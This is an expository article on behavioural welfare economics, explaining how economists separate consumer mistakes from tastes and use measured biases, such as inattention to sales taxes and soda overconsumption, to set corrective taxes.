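# Estimating consumer welfare after correcting for mistakes: internalities, information experiments and expert consumers

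## Mistakes, tastes and the welfare of consumers

Behavioural welfare economics is the study of how well off people are when some of their choices are mistakes. Economists usually judge whether a tax, a price change or a new product helps consumers from what they buy, assuming that people buy what is good for them. Since the early 2000s, a growing group of researchers has tried to measure welfare in dollars without that assumption. They have to separate people's errors from their tastes, then estimate how much the errors cost them.

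In 2013 the website of the American pharmacy chain CVS offered 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 of the chain's own brand for $1.99. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) point out in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* that the two products have the same dosage, directions and active ingredient, and that CVS invites customers to compare them. Many people still pay about three times as much for the national brand. In the purchase records used in the study, national brands made up a quarter of aspirin sales by volume and 60 percent of spending.

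These shoppers are not necessarily making a mistake, and we can't tell from their purchases alone which of them are. One may trust the big manufacturer's quality control, with some reason, since a store-brand painkiller went through a well-publicised recall in 2006 because some pills could contain metal fragments. Another may take comfort in a familiar name. A third may believe, wrongly, that Bayer does more for a headache. The placebo effect falls somewhere between a taste and a mistake, because if believing in Bayer makes it work better, correcting the belief takes away a real benefit.

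Bronnenberg and colleagues calculate that consumers would spend $44 billion less a year on packaged goods if they switched to a store brand wherever they could. Some of that money may pay for things shoppers would still want if they knew exactly what they were buying, and only the rest is waste.

### Why economists read welfare off choices

The standard approach is called revealed preference. In *Behavioral Public Economics*, Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) break it down into three premises: each person is the best judge of her own well-being, her judgments follow a single stable set of preferences, and she chooses what she judges best. If all three hold, the shopper who picks Bayer is better off with Bayer, whatever her reasons.

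This approach is attractive because it lets economists calculate welfare from prices and quantities. Suppose someone asks every shopper in a town the most she would pay for a packet of aspirin and ranks the answers from highest to lowest. The ranked answers form a demand curve, because the number of packets sold at any given price is the number of answers at or above it. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they do pay, added up over all buyers. A shopper who would have paid up to $8 and pays $6.29 contributes $1.71. On a graph, consumer surplus is the area below the demand curve and above the price. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent, so with an elasticity of 1.5, a 10 percent price rise cuts purchases by about 15 percent. Economists can use these quantities to estimate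 what a tax costs consumers without asking why they buy the product.

But the calculation works only if the most a person would pay for a product is what it is worth to her. Suppose a shopper would pay up to $5 extra for Bayer over the store brand, and Bayer costs $4.30 more. By the standard calculation, she gains 70 cents by buying Bayer. But suppose $4 of her $5 comes from a false belief that Bayer is stronger, and she would pay only $1 extra, for the familiar name, if she knew the facts. Then she loses $3.30 by buying Bayer, even though the standard calculation shows a gain.

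False beliefs are one way for this to happen. People may also fail to pay attention to something they could easily find out, such as how much electricity a light bulb will use over its life. Or they may know and attend to everything relevant and still give too much weight to immediate pleasure, as with potato chips. (Whether this last case is an error is disputed, as the end of this section discusses.) None of this requires people to have the wrong tastes. Bernheim and Taubinsky give the example of a man who chooses a sour apple over a pear because he thinks the apple is sweet. His preference for sweet apples over pears is reasonable, but his belief about this apple is false.

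### Internalities

Economists call a cost that one person's behaviour imposes on others, such as the smoke from a factory, an externality. In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) described a "within-person externality", or internality, which arises when someone ignores or underweighs a consequence of her own behaviour for herself.

Herrnstein and colleagues give the example of a consumer who lives on hamburger and caviar, both free. Hamburger tastes the same however much of it she has eaten lately, but caviar soon becomes less enjoyable if she eats it often. If she takes this into account, she will ration the caviar so that she always enjoys it more than hamburger. If she chooses whatever is more appealing at the moment, which they call melioration, she will eat caviar until it is no better than hamburger and lose the extra pleasure it gave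 her. In the formal version, eating caviar today lowers her enjoyment tomorrow, and she multiplies that future loss by a weight μ when she decides how much to eat. She maximises her utility over both days if μ is 1 and meliorates if μ is 0.

People sometimes behave like this in the laboratory. Herrnstein and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which 17 subjects had ten minutes to earn two cents for each press of one of two keys. The wait after pressing key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after pressing key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often the subject had pressed key 1 in the last ten choices. The best plan was to press key 2 every time, and a subject who always pressed key 1 would earn only 67 percent as much. Nobody found the best plan. All but one of the subjects pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and over 40 percent of them pressed it at least nine times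 in ten. In the new experiments of 1993, telling subjects how to earn the most only partly cured the tendency. Herrnstein and colleagues therefore allow for two kinds of cause: a person may not see the consequence or know what to do about it, or she may see it and find the immediate reward too tempting.

Later economists use "internality" more widely, as the following sections do, to mean a cost or forgone benefit that people impose on themselves by choosing mistakenly. The definition includes forgone benefits because some mistakes involve buying too little, as when a shopper passes over an efficient light bulb that would have saved her money. As Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023) stress in *Sin Taxes*, the internality depends on how much consumers underestimate a product's harm, not on the total harm. A smoker who knows the risks and weighs them properly has an internality of zero, even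 if smoking badly damages his lungs.

### Putting a price on a mistake

Measuring consumer welfare after correcting for mistakes requires two utility functions for the same person. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, call them decision utility and normative utility. Decision utility, U, is the function that a person's actual choices maximise, including any mistakes. Normative utility, V, is the function she would maximise if she were fully informed and unbiased. Where U and V agree, economists can infer her welfare from her choices, as the revealed preference approach assumes.

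Normative utility, V, has to leave room for things people care about other than their own sensations. Some of the literature does describe it as the pleasure people get from what they choose. For example, Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Congdon (2012), in *A Reduced-Form Approach to Behavioral Public Finance*, build their framework on the difference between decision utility and "experienced" utility. Bernheim and Taubinsky have a good counterexample. A vegan fries her vegetables in olive oil, though she thinks they taste better in butter. She is also forgetful, so if she once used butter, she would not remember it and would feel no guilt. She knows butter would give her the better experience, but she chooses oil because she thinks butter is wrong, and it would be odd to call that choice a mistake.

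Utility has no natural unit, so the gap between U and V needs converting into money. The usual device is the money-metric bias, written γ: the price cut that would change an unbiased person's demand as much as the bias does. Let D(p) be the amount a consumer actually buys at price p, and N(p) the amount she would buy if she maximised V. Then γ is the number that satisfies

D(p) = N(p − γ).

(In Allcott and colleagues' full definition, the hypothetical price cut comes with an offsetting reduction in income, so that the consumer responds to the lower price and not to being richer.) Equivalently, γ is the amount, in dollars, by which she overvalues one more unit. She buys too much if γ is positive and too little if it is negative. If the aspirin shopper thinks Bayer is worth $5 extra but would think it worth only $1 extra if informed, her γ is $4.

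The price elasticity of demand links a bias in quantities to a bias in dollars, γ. Bernheim and Taubinsky work through a case in which bias raises a consumer's purchases by 30 percent and the elasticity is 1.5. A price cut of 20 percent would have had the same effect, since 30 divided by 1.5 is 20, so γ is 20 percent of the price. Had the elasticity been 0.5, γ would have been about 60 percent of the price. A lower elasticity implies a larger γ because, when people barely respond to prices, it takes a big misjudgment to move their purchases by 30 percent.

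The welfare loss depends on γ and the excess quantity. Suppose a household buys 130 bottles at $1 each but would have bought 100 without the bias, and γ is 20 cents. The 101st bottle is worth almost the dollar it costs, so buying it loses the household almost nothing. The 130th is worth only 80 cents. If the value falls steadily in between, the average loss on the 30 extra bottles is 10 cents and the total is $3. On a graph, this loss is the triangle between the price and the unbiased demand curve. The first 100 bottles add nothing to the loss because the household would have bought them anyway.

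The calculation requires knowing how far the household's purchases were from what it would have bought without the mistake, but not whether it was misinformed, inattentive or weak-willed. This is convenient because psychologists and economists rarely agree on the right model of a given error. However, it makes the result depend entirely on N(p), a demand curve that nobody has observed.

### One choice, many explanations

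By watching the shopper through hundreds of price changes, a researcher could learn that she would pay exactly $5 extra for Bayer, but not how much of the $5 is taste and how much is error. It could be $5 of taste and no error, $1 of taste and $4 of error, or even $7 of taste and an error of minus $2, if she underrates something about Bayer that she would value. All these combinations predict the same purchases at every price, so more data of the same kind would not separate taste from error. Economists call this an identification problem.

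Defining a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences is circular, because the researcher finds biased choices by comparing them with true preferences, and finds true preferences by looking at unbiased choices. Bernheim and Taubinsky call this the circularity trap. Checking whether someone chooses consistently does not solve the problem. A man who likes oranges best, then bananas, then apples, but who always mistakes apples for oranges, will consistently pick apples over bananas, even though he would prefer the banana. Inconsistent choices are not much more informative. If a man orders a salad for next week's lunch when asked just after eating, and a sandwich when asked while hungry, something about the moment is affecting his choice, but we cannot tell from his orders alone which one is the mistake. Bernheim and Taubinsky conclude that it is "too much to hope that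 choices themselves can reveal which choices are unbiased."

Every method needs evidence about mistakes from somewhere other than the purchases being corrected. Some researchers use surveys to test what people know about a product and ask whether they consume more of it than they should. Others look at what experts buy for themselves, and assume that other people with similar tastes would buy the same if they knew as much. Others run experiments that inform a random group of shoppers and compare their choices with those of the rest. Researchers can also ask people what they would pay to receive information or a reminder, or to avoid it. Or they can look for purchases that vary with something that should be irrelevant, such as the weather on the day a person orders goods for later use.

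Each of these sources relies on assumptions. The comparison with experts assumes that experts want the same things as other people, which a later section discusses. For weather, Bernheim and Taubinsky observe that if people choose differently in rain and in sunshine, there is no obvious ground, without some further reason, for saying that it is the rain that distorts their judgment. The same general strategy is now used well beyond shopping. *Consumption Wedges* (Indarte, Kluender and colleagues, 2026) links people's financial transactions to surveys of their expectations and estimates how far each person's spending is from what it would be without frictions. These gaps can reflect financial constraints as well as behavioural causes, so a gap is not by itself evidence of a mistake.

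### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

An economist who claims to know what people would want if they thought clearly may just be replacing their tastes with his own. The most careful answer to this worry, given in Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) and refined in Bernheim's later work, is to discard the choices that people made under a demonstrable misunderstanding and respect all the others.

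In Bernheim and Taubinsky's version, a choice is a mistake, based on a demonstrable misunderstanding, only if it passes two tests. First, the person must be willing to reverse it, choosing an option she had rejected, when the decision is presented in another form or with a different menu. Second, the original choice must rest on an understanding of the options that conflicts with the information available to her, while the reversed choice must not. The definition avoids circularity because neither test refers to true preferences.

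By this standard, an aspirin shopper has made a mistake if she buys Bayer because she thinks the store brand contains a weaker drug, and would switch if she learned that it does not. A shopper who knows the ingredients are identical and buys Bayer for comfort has not made a mistake. Neither has one who is wrong about the ingredients but would still buy Bayer if she knew the truth.

The choices that survive may still conflict, so Bernheim and Rangel count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This sometimes gives a range of values instead of a single number. If the least a man would accept for his football tickets is $50 in one setting and $60 in another, and he shows no sign of confusion in either, we can say only that the tickets are worth between $50 and $60 to him.

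The criterion works well for false beliefs, because one can check a belief against the facts, but it is much harder to apply to self-control. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a woman who in the morning wants salad for lunch, and at lunchtime wants pizza. Many economists accept her morning choice and treat the pizza as a lapse. Yet she understands both dishes equally well at both times, so neither choice rests on a misunderstanding, and one could just as well argue that she overthinks things in the morning. If both choices count, the criterion supports only modest conclusions, for example that she is better off with salad and an extra 50 cents than with pizza, provided that she would take that deal both in the morning and at noon. Addiction may be different, since there is neurological evidence that cues linked to a drug inflate an addict's forecast of the reward. Outside such cases, a dollar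 figure for weak self-control depends on a decision to trust people's plans over their later choices, and the evidence for that decision is much weaker than the evidence that two aspirins contain the same drug.

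## From individual mistakes to the size of a corrective tax

When people buy too much of something by mistake, a government can discourage them with a tax. Under the rule for externalities, which dates from Arthur Pigou's work of 1920, each buyer pays a tax equal to the harm that one more unit does to other people. The rule for internalities is similar, except that the right tax depends on which mistaken buyers respond to it.

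### The gain from a tax

The household in the earlier example buys 130 bottles at $1 each but would buy 100 without its bias, because it overvalues another bottle by 20 cents (its γ). The government adds a tax of t dollars per bottle and returns the revenue to households as a fixed sum. The household first gives up a bottle it thought was worth exactly $1. That bottle was really worth 80 cents and cost $1 to make, so giving it up produces a gain of 20 cents, or γ. As the tax rises, the household gives up bottles it values more. It thought the last of these was worth 1 + t dollars, so the gain from giving that one up is only γ − t. If demand is a straight line, the average gain is halfway between the two, at γ − t/2.

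Let b be the slope of the household's demand, meaning the number of bottles by which it cuts its purchases when the price rises by $1. A tax of t makes it give up bt bottles, so the total gain is

b(γt − t²/2).

The first term is the benefit of undoing the mistake. The second is the ordinary cost of a tax, which even a household with no bias would bear. Here b is 150, since a 20-cent price rise would cut purchases by 30 bottles. A 20-cent tax therefore gains $3, the whole loss calculated in the last section. A 10-cent tax and a 30-cent tax each gain $2.25, so a government that sets the tax 50% too low or too high still gets three quarters of the benefit. A 40-cent tax gains nothing, because the household then buys 70 bottles, which is 30 too few instead of 30 too many.

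Other households have other slopes and other biases. Adding up their gains gives

B(γ̄t − t²/2),

where B is the sum of all the slopes and γ̄ is the average marginal bias: the mean of γ across consumers, each weighted by how much their demand responds to the policy. If each unit also does e dollars of harm to other people, every unit that someone gives up saves e as well, and the gain becomes B[(γ̄ + e)t − t²/2]. Raising the tax a little further adds to this total as long as t is below γ̄ + e, and subtracts from it afterwards. The best tax is therefore

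t = γ̄ + e.

Economists call γ̄, e and the slope of demand sufficient statistics because they are enough to calculate the welfare effect without a full model of why people err. Straight-line demand simplifies the algebra, but the rule does not depend on it. *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) shows that, for a demand curve of any shape, a corrective tax or subsidy should rise until it equals the average bias of the people who are close to changing their minds at the price that includes it. These may not be the same people who were wavering at the original price, so one has to know the bias at the new price.

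The rule also assumes that producers pass the whole tax on to buyers, that the product takes up a small part of anyone's budget, and that people who give it up don't switch to something just as bad for them. Allcott and colleagues calculate that if 30 percent of the money people stop spending on the taxed good goes to other goods with the same bias and external harm per dollar, the corrective benefit falls by 30 percent. The same correction applies when people avoid a city tax by shopping outside the city.

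The last assumption is that a dollar is worth as much to one person as to another. This matters because the sums that change hands are much larger than the gain. With a 20-cent tax, the household above pays $20 in tax on its 100 bottles. It is $3 better off if it gets the $20 back, but $17 worse off if the money goes to someone else.

### Whose mistakes count

Suppose there are two types of consumer in equal numbers. Type A overvalues the product by $4 and has a demand slope of 1, so each dollar of tax makes A buy one unit less. Type B has no bias and a slope of 3. The simple average of their biases is $2, but the average marginal bias is (1 × 4 + 3 × 0)/4, or $1, because three of every four units the tax removes would have been bought by B, who values the product correctly.

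A $1 tax gains 3.5 from A and loses 1.5 from B, for a total of 2. A $2 tax, equal to the simple average of the two types' mistakes, gains 6 from A and loses 6 from B, for a total of zero. If the government could tax each type separately, it would tax A at $4 and B at zero and gain 8. The best uniform tax, $1, achieves only a quarter of that. If the mistakes stayed the same but the slopes were swapped, so that the biased type was the more responsive one, the best uniform tax would rise to $3 and achieve three quarters of the possible gain.

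Even terrible mistakes can justify no tax at all if the people making them don't respond to the price. In Bernheim and Rangel's 2004 model of addiction, environmental cues trigger drug use that does not depend on the price, so a tax would take addicts' money without changing that use. Allcott and colleagues point out that the people who do respond to a tax in this model are not making a mistake, so γ̄ is zero however much the addicts harm themselves.

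### From cigarettes to mistakes in general

The first work on internality taxes concerned one mistake, weak self-control. According to Lockwood and Taubinsky's *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2017), Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi (2004) studied who gains and loses from cigarette taxes when smokers have self-control problems. Poorer smokers could be better off if the tax made them cut down enough, since the benefit of smoking less could exceed what they paid in tax. Gruber and Kőszegi did not derive the best tax in that setting.

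In 2006, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described the same weakness with a single number, β. Someone eating potato chips gets immediate pleasure m and suffers a later health cost h. She ought to maximise m − h, but when the bag is open she maximises m − βh, with β below 1. Her γ, the amount by which she overvalues one more bag, is (1 − β) times that bag's health cost, or 30 cents if the cost is $1 and β is 0.7. Allcott and Taubinsky restate the main result in terms of γ̄. If nobody undervalues the product and at least some of the people who respond to the tax overvalue it, γ̄ is positive, and so is the best tax.

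As the last section explained, people can disagree about whether her plans or her cravings should count. Lockwood and Taubinsky let the policymaker give weight κ to her plans and 1 − κ to her cravings. The bias then shrinks to κ(1 − β) times the health cost. With equal weights, the 30-cent bias becomes 15 cents, so a disagreement about κ changes the tax as much as a disagreement about β would.

In 2012 Mullainathan and colleagues presented a framework that no longer depended on any one psychological cause. It covers people choosing whether to buy a product and gives a simple way to estimate their bias, provided everyone on the verge of buying is equally biased. Allcott and Taubinsky allowed the bias to differ among these people, in direction as well as size. If errors average zero among people at each level of apparent willingness to pay, the best corrective tax is zero, even if nearly everyone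 is making a mistake.

### Measuring bias by an equivalent price change

The simple way to estimate bias is to remove it, measure how much total sales change, and calculate the price change that would have had the same effect on sales. Allcott and Taubinsky call this price change the equivalent price metric. The best-known example comes from American shops, where shelf prices usually exclude the sales tax added at the till.

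Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, ran an experiment in a supermarket in Northern California where the sales tax was 7.375 percent. For three weeks in early 2006, they put an extra tag under the usual price tag of about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories, showing the total with tax. Sales of these products fell by about 8 percent compared with other products in the same aisle and with toiletries in two other stores, even though the amount shoppers paid had not changed. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, near the top of the study's range, leaving the tax off the tag had raised sales as much as a price cut of a little over 5 percent.

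One can also express the result as the weight, θ, that shoppers place on the tax. A shopper with θ = 1 takes full account of it, and one with θ = 0 ignores it. A shopper's bias in dollars is (1 − θ) times the tax. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, give the supermarket estimate of θ as 0.35 and calculate its standard error as about 0.18. So shoppers reacted as if the tax were about a third of its actual size, though this estimate is imprecise.

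New tags might put people off for reasons unrelated to tax. Chetty and colleagues could not rule this out, so they also compared two kinds of tax on alcohol between 1970 and 2003. States charge an excise tax, which is included in the posted price, and a sales tax, which buyers usually see only at the till. Increases in the excise tax reduced beer consumption by about ten times as much as similar increases in the sales tax, and the difference persisted over time. The implied θ of 0.06 supports the supermarket result only weakly, because its standard error of about 0.67 is too large to rule out either 0 or 1.

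Shoppers may have known about the tax and overlooked it, or they may not have known about it. When Chetty and colleagues surveyed people at the store, the median respondent knew the tax status of seven products out of eight. *Salience and taxation* (2012), a short reply with nearly the same title, uses the survey's finding that 20 percent of shoppers wrongly thought toothpaste was untaxed, and attributes 31 percent of the fall in sales to new information. The distinction hardly matters for the welfare calculation, since the tag corrects both ignorance and inattention. How long the mistake lasts matters more. *Tax Salience and Attention Variation* (Ishida and Nakazono, 2022) studied a change in price tags in Japan and found that only less-educated consumers underreacted to the less visible tax, and that the effect was short-lived. This fits poorly with the lasting gap in the American beer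 data.

### When the equivalent price metric gives the right tax

In the example of types A and B, the equivalent price metric equals the average marginal bias. Removing A's bias would cut total purchases by 4 units, as would a $1 price rise, so the metric is $1. The two measures are equal because both types have straight-line demand and each type responds to prices equally strongly with and without the bias. They are also approximately equal when everyone on the point of buying has the same bias.

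The equivalent price metric can be badly wrong when purchases are yes-or-no and biases vary across people. In Allcott and Taubinsky's example, some people undervalue an efficient light bulb so much that they prefer the old kind by at least $2. A $1 subsidy doesn't sway any of them. The only people who switch because of it were making no mistake, so the average marginal bias for that subsidy is zero. Yet informing everyone would raise sales, so the equivalent price metric is positive, which seems to justify a subsidy.

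The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose some people overvalue a product, others undervalue it, and correcting everyone would change who buys it but not how many buy it at any price. The equivalent price metric is then zero at every price. But when the price is low, most people buy, and the few who are close to indifferent tend to undervalue the product, while at a high price the few close to indifferent tend to overvalue it. The average marginal bias can be large in either case, and no study of total sales would detect it.

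This is a practical problem because most experiments in shops measure total sales. In Allcott and Taubinsky's lightbulb data, the equivalent price metric is only about half the average marginal bias at market prices. To find the average marginal bias directly, a researcher has to record what each person would pay before and after the correction, then average the changes among people who started with the same valuation.

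### Why variation in attention is costly

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones took that approach to sales taxes. They recruited shoppers from the 45 American states with a sales tax and offered them 20 ordinary household products online. In the first round, shoppers were randomly assigned to face no tax, their home city's tax, or three times that tax. In the second round, nobody faced any tax. In both rounds, shoppers used a slider to set the highest tag price at which they would buy each product. About a quarter of them received a $20 budget and had one of their decisions carried out, and a market research company shipped whatever they had bought.

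The 2,998 people in the final sample gave the ordinary tax an average weight of 0.25 and the tripled tax an average weight of just under 0.5. Lack of knowledge explains little of this underweighting, since 52 percent could state their local rate exactly and the average guess was 7.05 percent against a true average of 7.32. The weights themselves are less secure than the difference between them. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones excluded the 29 percent of participants who misunderstood which tax applied, and including them lowered the weights to about 0.11 and 0.29.

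An average of 0.25 could mean that everybody notices a quarter of the tax, or that a quarter of people notice all of it and the rest notice none. In the second case, some people may buy the product while others who value it more do not. Suppose a product costs $5 to make and the tax is 50 cents. An attentive shopper who values it at $5.40 doesn't buy it, while an inattentive one who values it at $5.10 does. If everyone underreacted by the same amount, the buyers would still be the people who value the product most.

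Economists measure the damage as an efficiency cost: the value that people lose when a tax distorts their purchases, over and above the revenue it raises. For a small new tax on a product with a fixed cost of production, it is approximately

½ × t² × slope of demand × (mean of θ squared + variance of θ).

If everyone has a θ of 0.25, the bracketed term is 0.0625. If a quarter of people have a θ of 1 and the rest have a θ of 0, it is 0.25, four times as much. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones estimate that, at existing tax rates, variation between people raises the efficiency cost by over 200 percent compared with the usual assumption that everyone makes the same error. Tripling the tax also adds to the efficiency cost because people start reacting to the part of the old tax that they used to ignore. Allowing for this raises the estimated cost by 336 percent.

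The result affects whether a corrective tax should be included in the posted price or added at the till, as well as how large it should be. If everyone ignored the same share of a tax on soda, the government could compensate by setting a higher rate. When some people ignore the tax and others don't, no rate is right for both groups, and if the harm to correct is large, a tax in the posted price does better than one added at the till. Variance also matters for labels, which can improve the average choice and still lower welfare.

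### Adding redistribution

Many taxes on unhealthy products fall mainly on poorer people, who buy more of them. The poor may also gain most from buying less. Allcott and colleagues (2019) put both considerations into one formula. They give each income group a welfare weight, g, which is the value the policymaker places on an extra dollar for someone in that group. The weights average 1 and are higher for the poor. The best tax is then approximately

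t = γ̄(1 + σ) + e + Cov(g, s_pref) / (ds/dt).

The first two terms, γ̄(1 + σ) + e, are the corrective part, and the last term is the redistributive part. Here s is average consumption, ds/dt is its response to the tax (which is negative), and Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. s_pref is the part of the difference in consumption between income groups that comes from different tastes.

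σ measures how much the correction is concentrated among people with high welfare weights. It is the covariance between g and the product of each group's bias, price elasticity and consumption, each relative to its average. Suppose a poor group has a weight of 1.2 and a rich group of equal size has a weight of 0.8. The poor buy 14 units a month and the rich buy 6, with the same bias and elasticity. The poor then get 1.4 times the average correction and the rich get 0.6 times. The average benefit weighted by g is (1.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.6)/2, or 1.08, compared with 1 unweighted, so σ is 0.08. An average marginal bias of 50 cents therefore justifies a corrective tax of 50 × 1.08, or 54 cents.

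The external harm e has no such multiplier because people other than the drinker bear it. When a poor man drinks too much soda because of a mistake, he suffers the harm himself, so correcting the mistake benefits someone whose welfare has a high weight. If his drinking also raises the cost of public health insurance, taxpayers in general pay for it, and they would pay just as much if the drinker were rich.

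The redistributive part, by contrast, usually lowers the tax. If the poor have a stronger taste for the product, the covariance is positive, and it is divided by the change in consumption that the tax causes, which is negative. In the example, if the whole gap between 14 and 6 units is a matter of taste, the covariance is 0.8. When a $1 tax would cut average consumption by 8 units, the redistributive part is minus 10 cents and the best tax is 44 cents (leaving out e). When the same tax would cut consumption by only 1 unit, the redistributive part is minus 80 cents and the formula gives a subsidy of 26 cents, even though people already buy too much of the product. This happens because a tax does little to correct the mistakes of people who hardly respond to it, but they still have to pay it.

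Only tastes enter the redistributive part because the government also has an income tax. If people buy the product because they are poor and would stop if they earned more, the government can compensate them through the income tax, with the same effect on their incentive to work as a lower tax on the product. The redistributive part is then zero, and the best tax in the example is the full 54 cents, higher than if the policymaker cared nothing about inequality. But if low earners like the product more, and would still like it on a higher salary, keeping it cheap helps them in a way the income tax can't match, because they keep the benefit when they earn more.

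A city that taxes soda cannot change the national income tax. For that case, Allcott and colleagues replace s_pref with the whole difference in consumption between rich and poor, and add a term for the tax's effect on work. Both versions require estimates of bias by income group, which for soda come from a survey of nutrition knowledge and self-control.

### Evaluating a ban

A ban is equivalent to a tax so high that nobody buys the product. To evaluate a ban, Allcott and Taubinsky start at the current price and raise the tax in small steps until no buyers remain. At each step, they take the difference between what the people who stop buying think they lose and the average marginal bias at that point on the demand curve. The sum of these differences is the welfare effect of the ban.

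Imagine 100 people who buy an old model of heater when a more efficient one is available. Forty of them think they are $1 better off with the old model, but overvalue it by $3 on average because they overlook the running costs. Switching would make them $2 better off on average, or $80 in total. Another 30 think they are $3 better off with the old model and overvalue it by $3, so switching would leave them no better or worse off. The last 30 think they are $8 better off with the old model, perhaps because the new heater is noisy, and overvalue it by only $2. Switching would make each of them $6 worse off, or $180 in total. Banning the old model therefore costs these buyers $100 overall, while a $2 tax on it, which makes only the first group switch, produces a gain of $80.

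The average bias of all 100 buyers is $2.70. This is a poor guide to the tax, which changes the choices only of people who are close to switching. But for the ban, which makes everyone buy the new model, it is the right figure to compare with the $3.70 by which the average buyer thinks she is better off with the old model. Allcott and Taubinsky use this method to ask whether ignorance of energy costs could justify banning incandescent light bulbs.

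A ban requires much more evidence than a modest tax. The researcher has to know how much the most devoted buyers would pay, which may be far above any price a shop has charged, and how much of that is a mistake. These buyers are few, but each can lose a lot, and in the heater example the result depends on them. The estimate of bias must also include every relevant mistake. An experiment that informs people about running costs doesn't measure the bias of a buyer who knows those costs but is too impatient to care, so the researcher must include any remaining bias, along with any harm to other people, in the comparison at each step.

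## Measuring bias with knowledge tests and self-control surveys

To choose a soda tax with the formula in the last section, a government has to know how much soda people would drink if they made no mistakes. Allcott and colleagues estimate this with what they call the counterfactual normative consumer method. They tested people on nutrition, asked them whether they drink too many sugary drinks, and compared the answers with their households' purchases. People who know less about nutrition and report less self-control buy more of these drinks. The researchers use the size of this difference to predict what each household would buy if its members knew as much as a dietitian and never drank more than they thought they should.

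### Matching a survey to shopping records

The shopping records come from Nielsen Homescan, a panel of about 61,000 American households that scan the barcodes of the groceries they bring home. The researchers count soft drinks, sports and energy drinks, sweetened fruit drinks, and bottled tea and coffee as sugary drinks, but not diet drinks or pure fruit juice. The average household bought 156 litres of sugary drinks a year. Households with incomes below $10,000 bought about 101 litres per adult, roughly twice as much as those with incomes above $100,000.

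In October 2017 Nielsen sent a survey to these households, and 20,640 people in 18,159 of them completed it. Much of it was a nutrition test of 28 questions taken from a questionnaire that public health researchers often use. People had to say, for example, which of three yogurts contains the least sugar and what kind of fat olive oil mainly contains. The average respondent got 70 percent right.

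To measure self-control, the researchers asked people how much they agreed that they have sugary drinks more often than they should. They scored "not at all" as 1, "somewhat" as 2/3, "mostly" as 1/3 and "definitely" as 0. If the household had a second head, usually a partner, respondents answered the same question about that person. The average score was 0.77 for people's own drinking and 0.67 for the other person's. People may judge their partners more harshly than themselves, or their partners may drink more.

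Someone who drinks a lot of soda because she loves it is not making a mistake, so the researchers also had to measure tastes. They asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how much they enjoy each of seven kinds of drink, leaving health aside, and how important staying healthy is to them.

### Predicting purchases without bias

Households in the bottom tenth for nutrition knowledge buy more than twice as many sugary drinks as households in the top tenth. The gap is just as wide between households whose main shopper "definitely" drinks more than she should and those whose main shopper answers "not at all". But people who know little about nutrition also tend to be poorer, and poorer people like soda more, so the raw gaps overstate the effect of ignorance. Allcott and colleagues therefore compare households with similar tastes, health concerns, incomes, education and family circumstances in the same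 county. They estimate that

log purchases = a − 0.854K − 0.825S,

where K is the share of nutrition questions a household gets right, S is its self-control score, and a stands for everything else in the comparison. A household that scores ten percentage points higher on the test buys about 8 percent less. One that answers "somewhat" instead of "not at all" buys about 32 percent more.

The researchers then decide what an unbiased household would score. They take 0.92, the average test score of the 24 dietitians and nutritionists among the respondents, as the score of a fully informed consumer. For self-control, they use 1, the score of someone who says she does not drink more than she should.

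The average household scores 0.70 on the knowledge test and 0.77 for self-control. Raising its knowledge to 0.92 would lower the log of its purchases by 0.854 × 0.22, or 0.188. Raising its self-control to 1 would lower it by a further 0.825 × 0.23, or 0.190. Together, these changes lower log purchases by 0.378, so the household would buy about 31 percent less, and knowledge and self-control each account for about half of the fall.

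This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how unhealthy soda is. Lockwood and Taubinsky's 2017 version of the study needed one because it multiplied the health cost of soda by a measure of present focus from laboratory experiments about money and effort. The newer method assumes that people with a dietitian's knowledge and no regrets about how much soda they drink weigh the harm correctly, however large it is.

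The last step converts the excess into money by dividing it by the price elasticity, as in the first section. In the study's example, a 15 percent excess with an elasticity of 1.5 is equivalent to a 10 percent price cut. With the researchers' elasticity of about 1.39, γ for the household above is 0.378/1.39, or 27 percent of the price. Sugary drinks cost 3.63 cents an ounce on average, so the household overvalues another ounce by about 1 cent.

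Any error in the elasticity causes an error in γ. Shops tend to charge more when demand is high, which makes customers look less responsive to prices than they are. To avoid this bias, the researchers use the fact that each supermarket chain changes its prices in all its stores at about the same time, but different chains do so at different times. If Safeway puts Gatorade on sale, people who usually buy Gatorade at Safeway face a lower price for reasons unrelated to their own demand. Using each chain's prices in other counties, the researchers estimate an average elasticity of 1.37. A simple comparison of prices and purchases gives 0.71, which would have almost doubled γ.

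The true elasticity may be lower than 1.37 because the records leave out restaurants and vending machines. If people buy less soda at restaurants when the supermarket has a sale, their total soda consumption changes by less than the records suggest. In that case, the study underestimates γ.

### How much people overconsume

Allcott and colleagues predict that the average household would buy 31 percent fewer sugary drinks if it were unbiased. The figure is 37 percent for households with incomes below $10,000 and 27 percent for those above $100,000, because poorer people did worse on the nutrition test and reported less self-control. The average marginal bias is 0.91 cents an ounce, or about 11 cents on a 12-ounce can. It ranges from 1.10 cents an ounce in the poorest group to 0.83 in the richest.

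People also reported how much they drink, including away from home. Their answers total 88 litres a year per person, compared with 63 litres per adult in the 2016 shopping records. When the researchers use these reports instead of purchases, they predict that people would drink 37 percent less without bias (48 percent less in the poorest group and 32 percent less in the richest). Using the reports also raises the average marginal bias to 2.14 cents an ounce.

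The average marginal bias in money terms more than doubles, while the percentage rises only slightly. One reason is that the percentage is an unweighted average over people, whereas the average marginal bias gives more weight to those who drink more. In the self-reports, the link between heavy drinking and poor self-control is more than twice as strong as in the shopping records.

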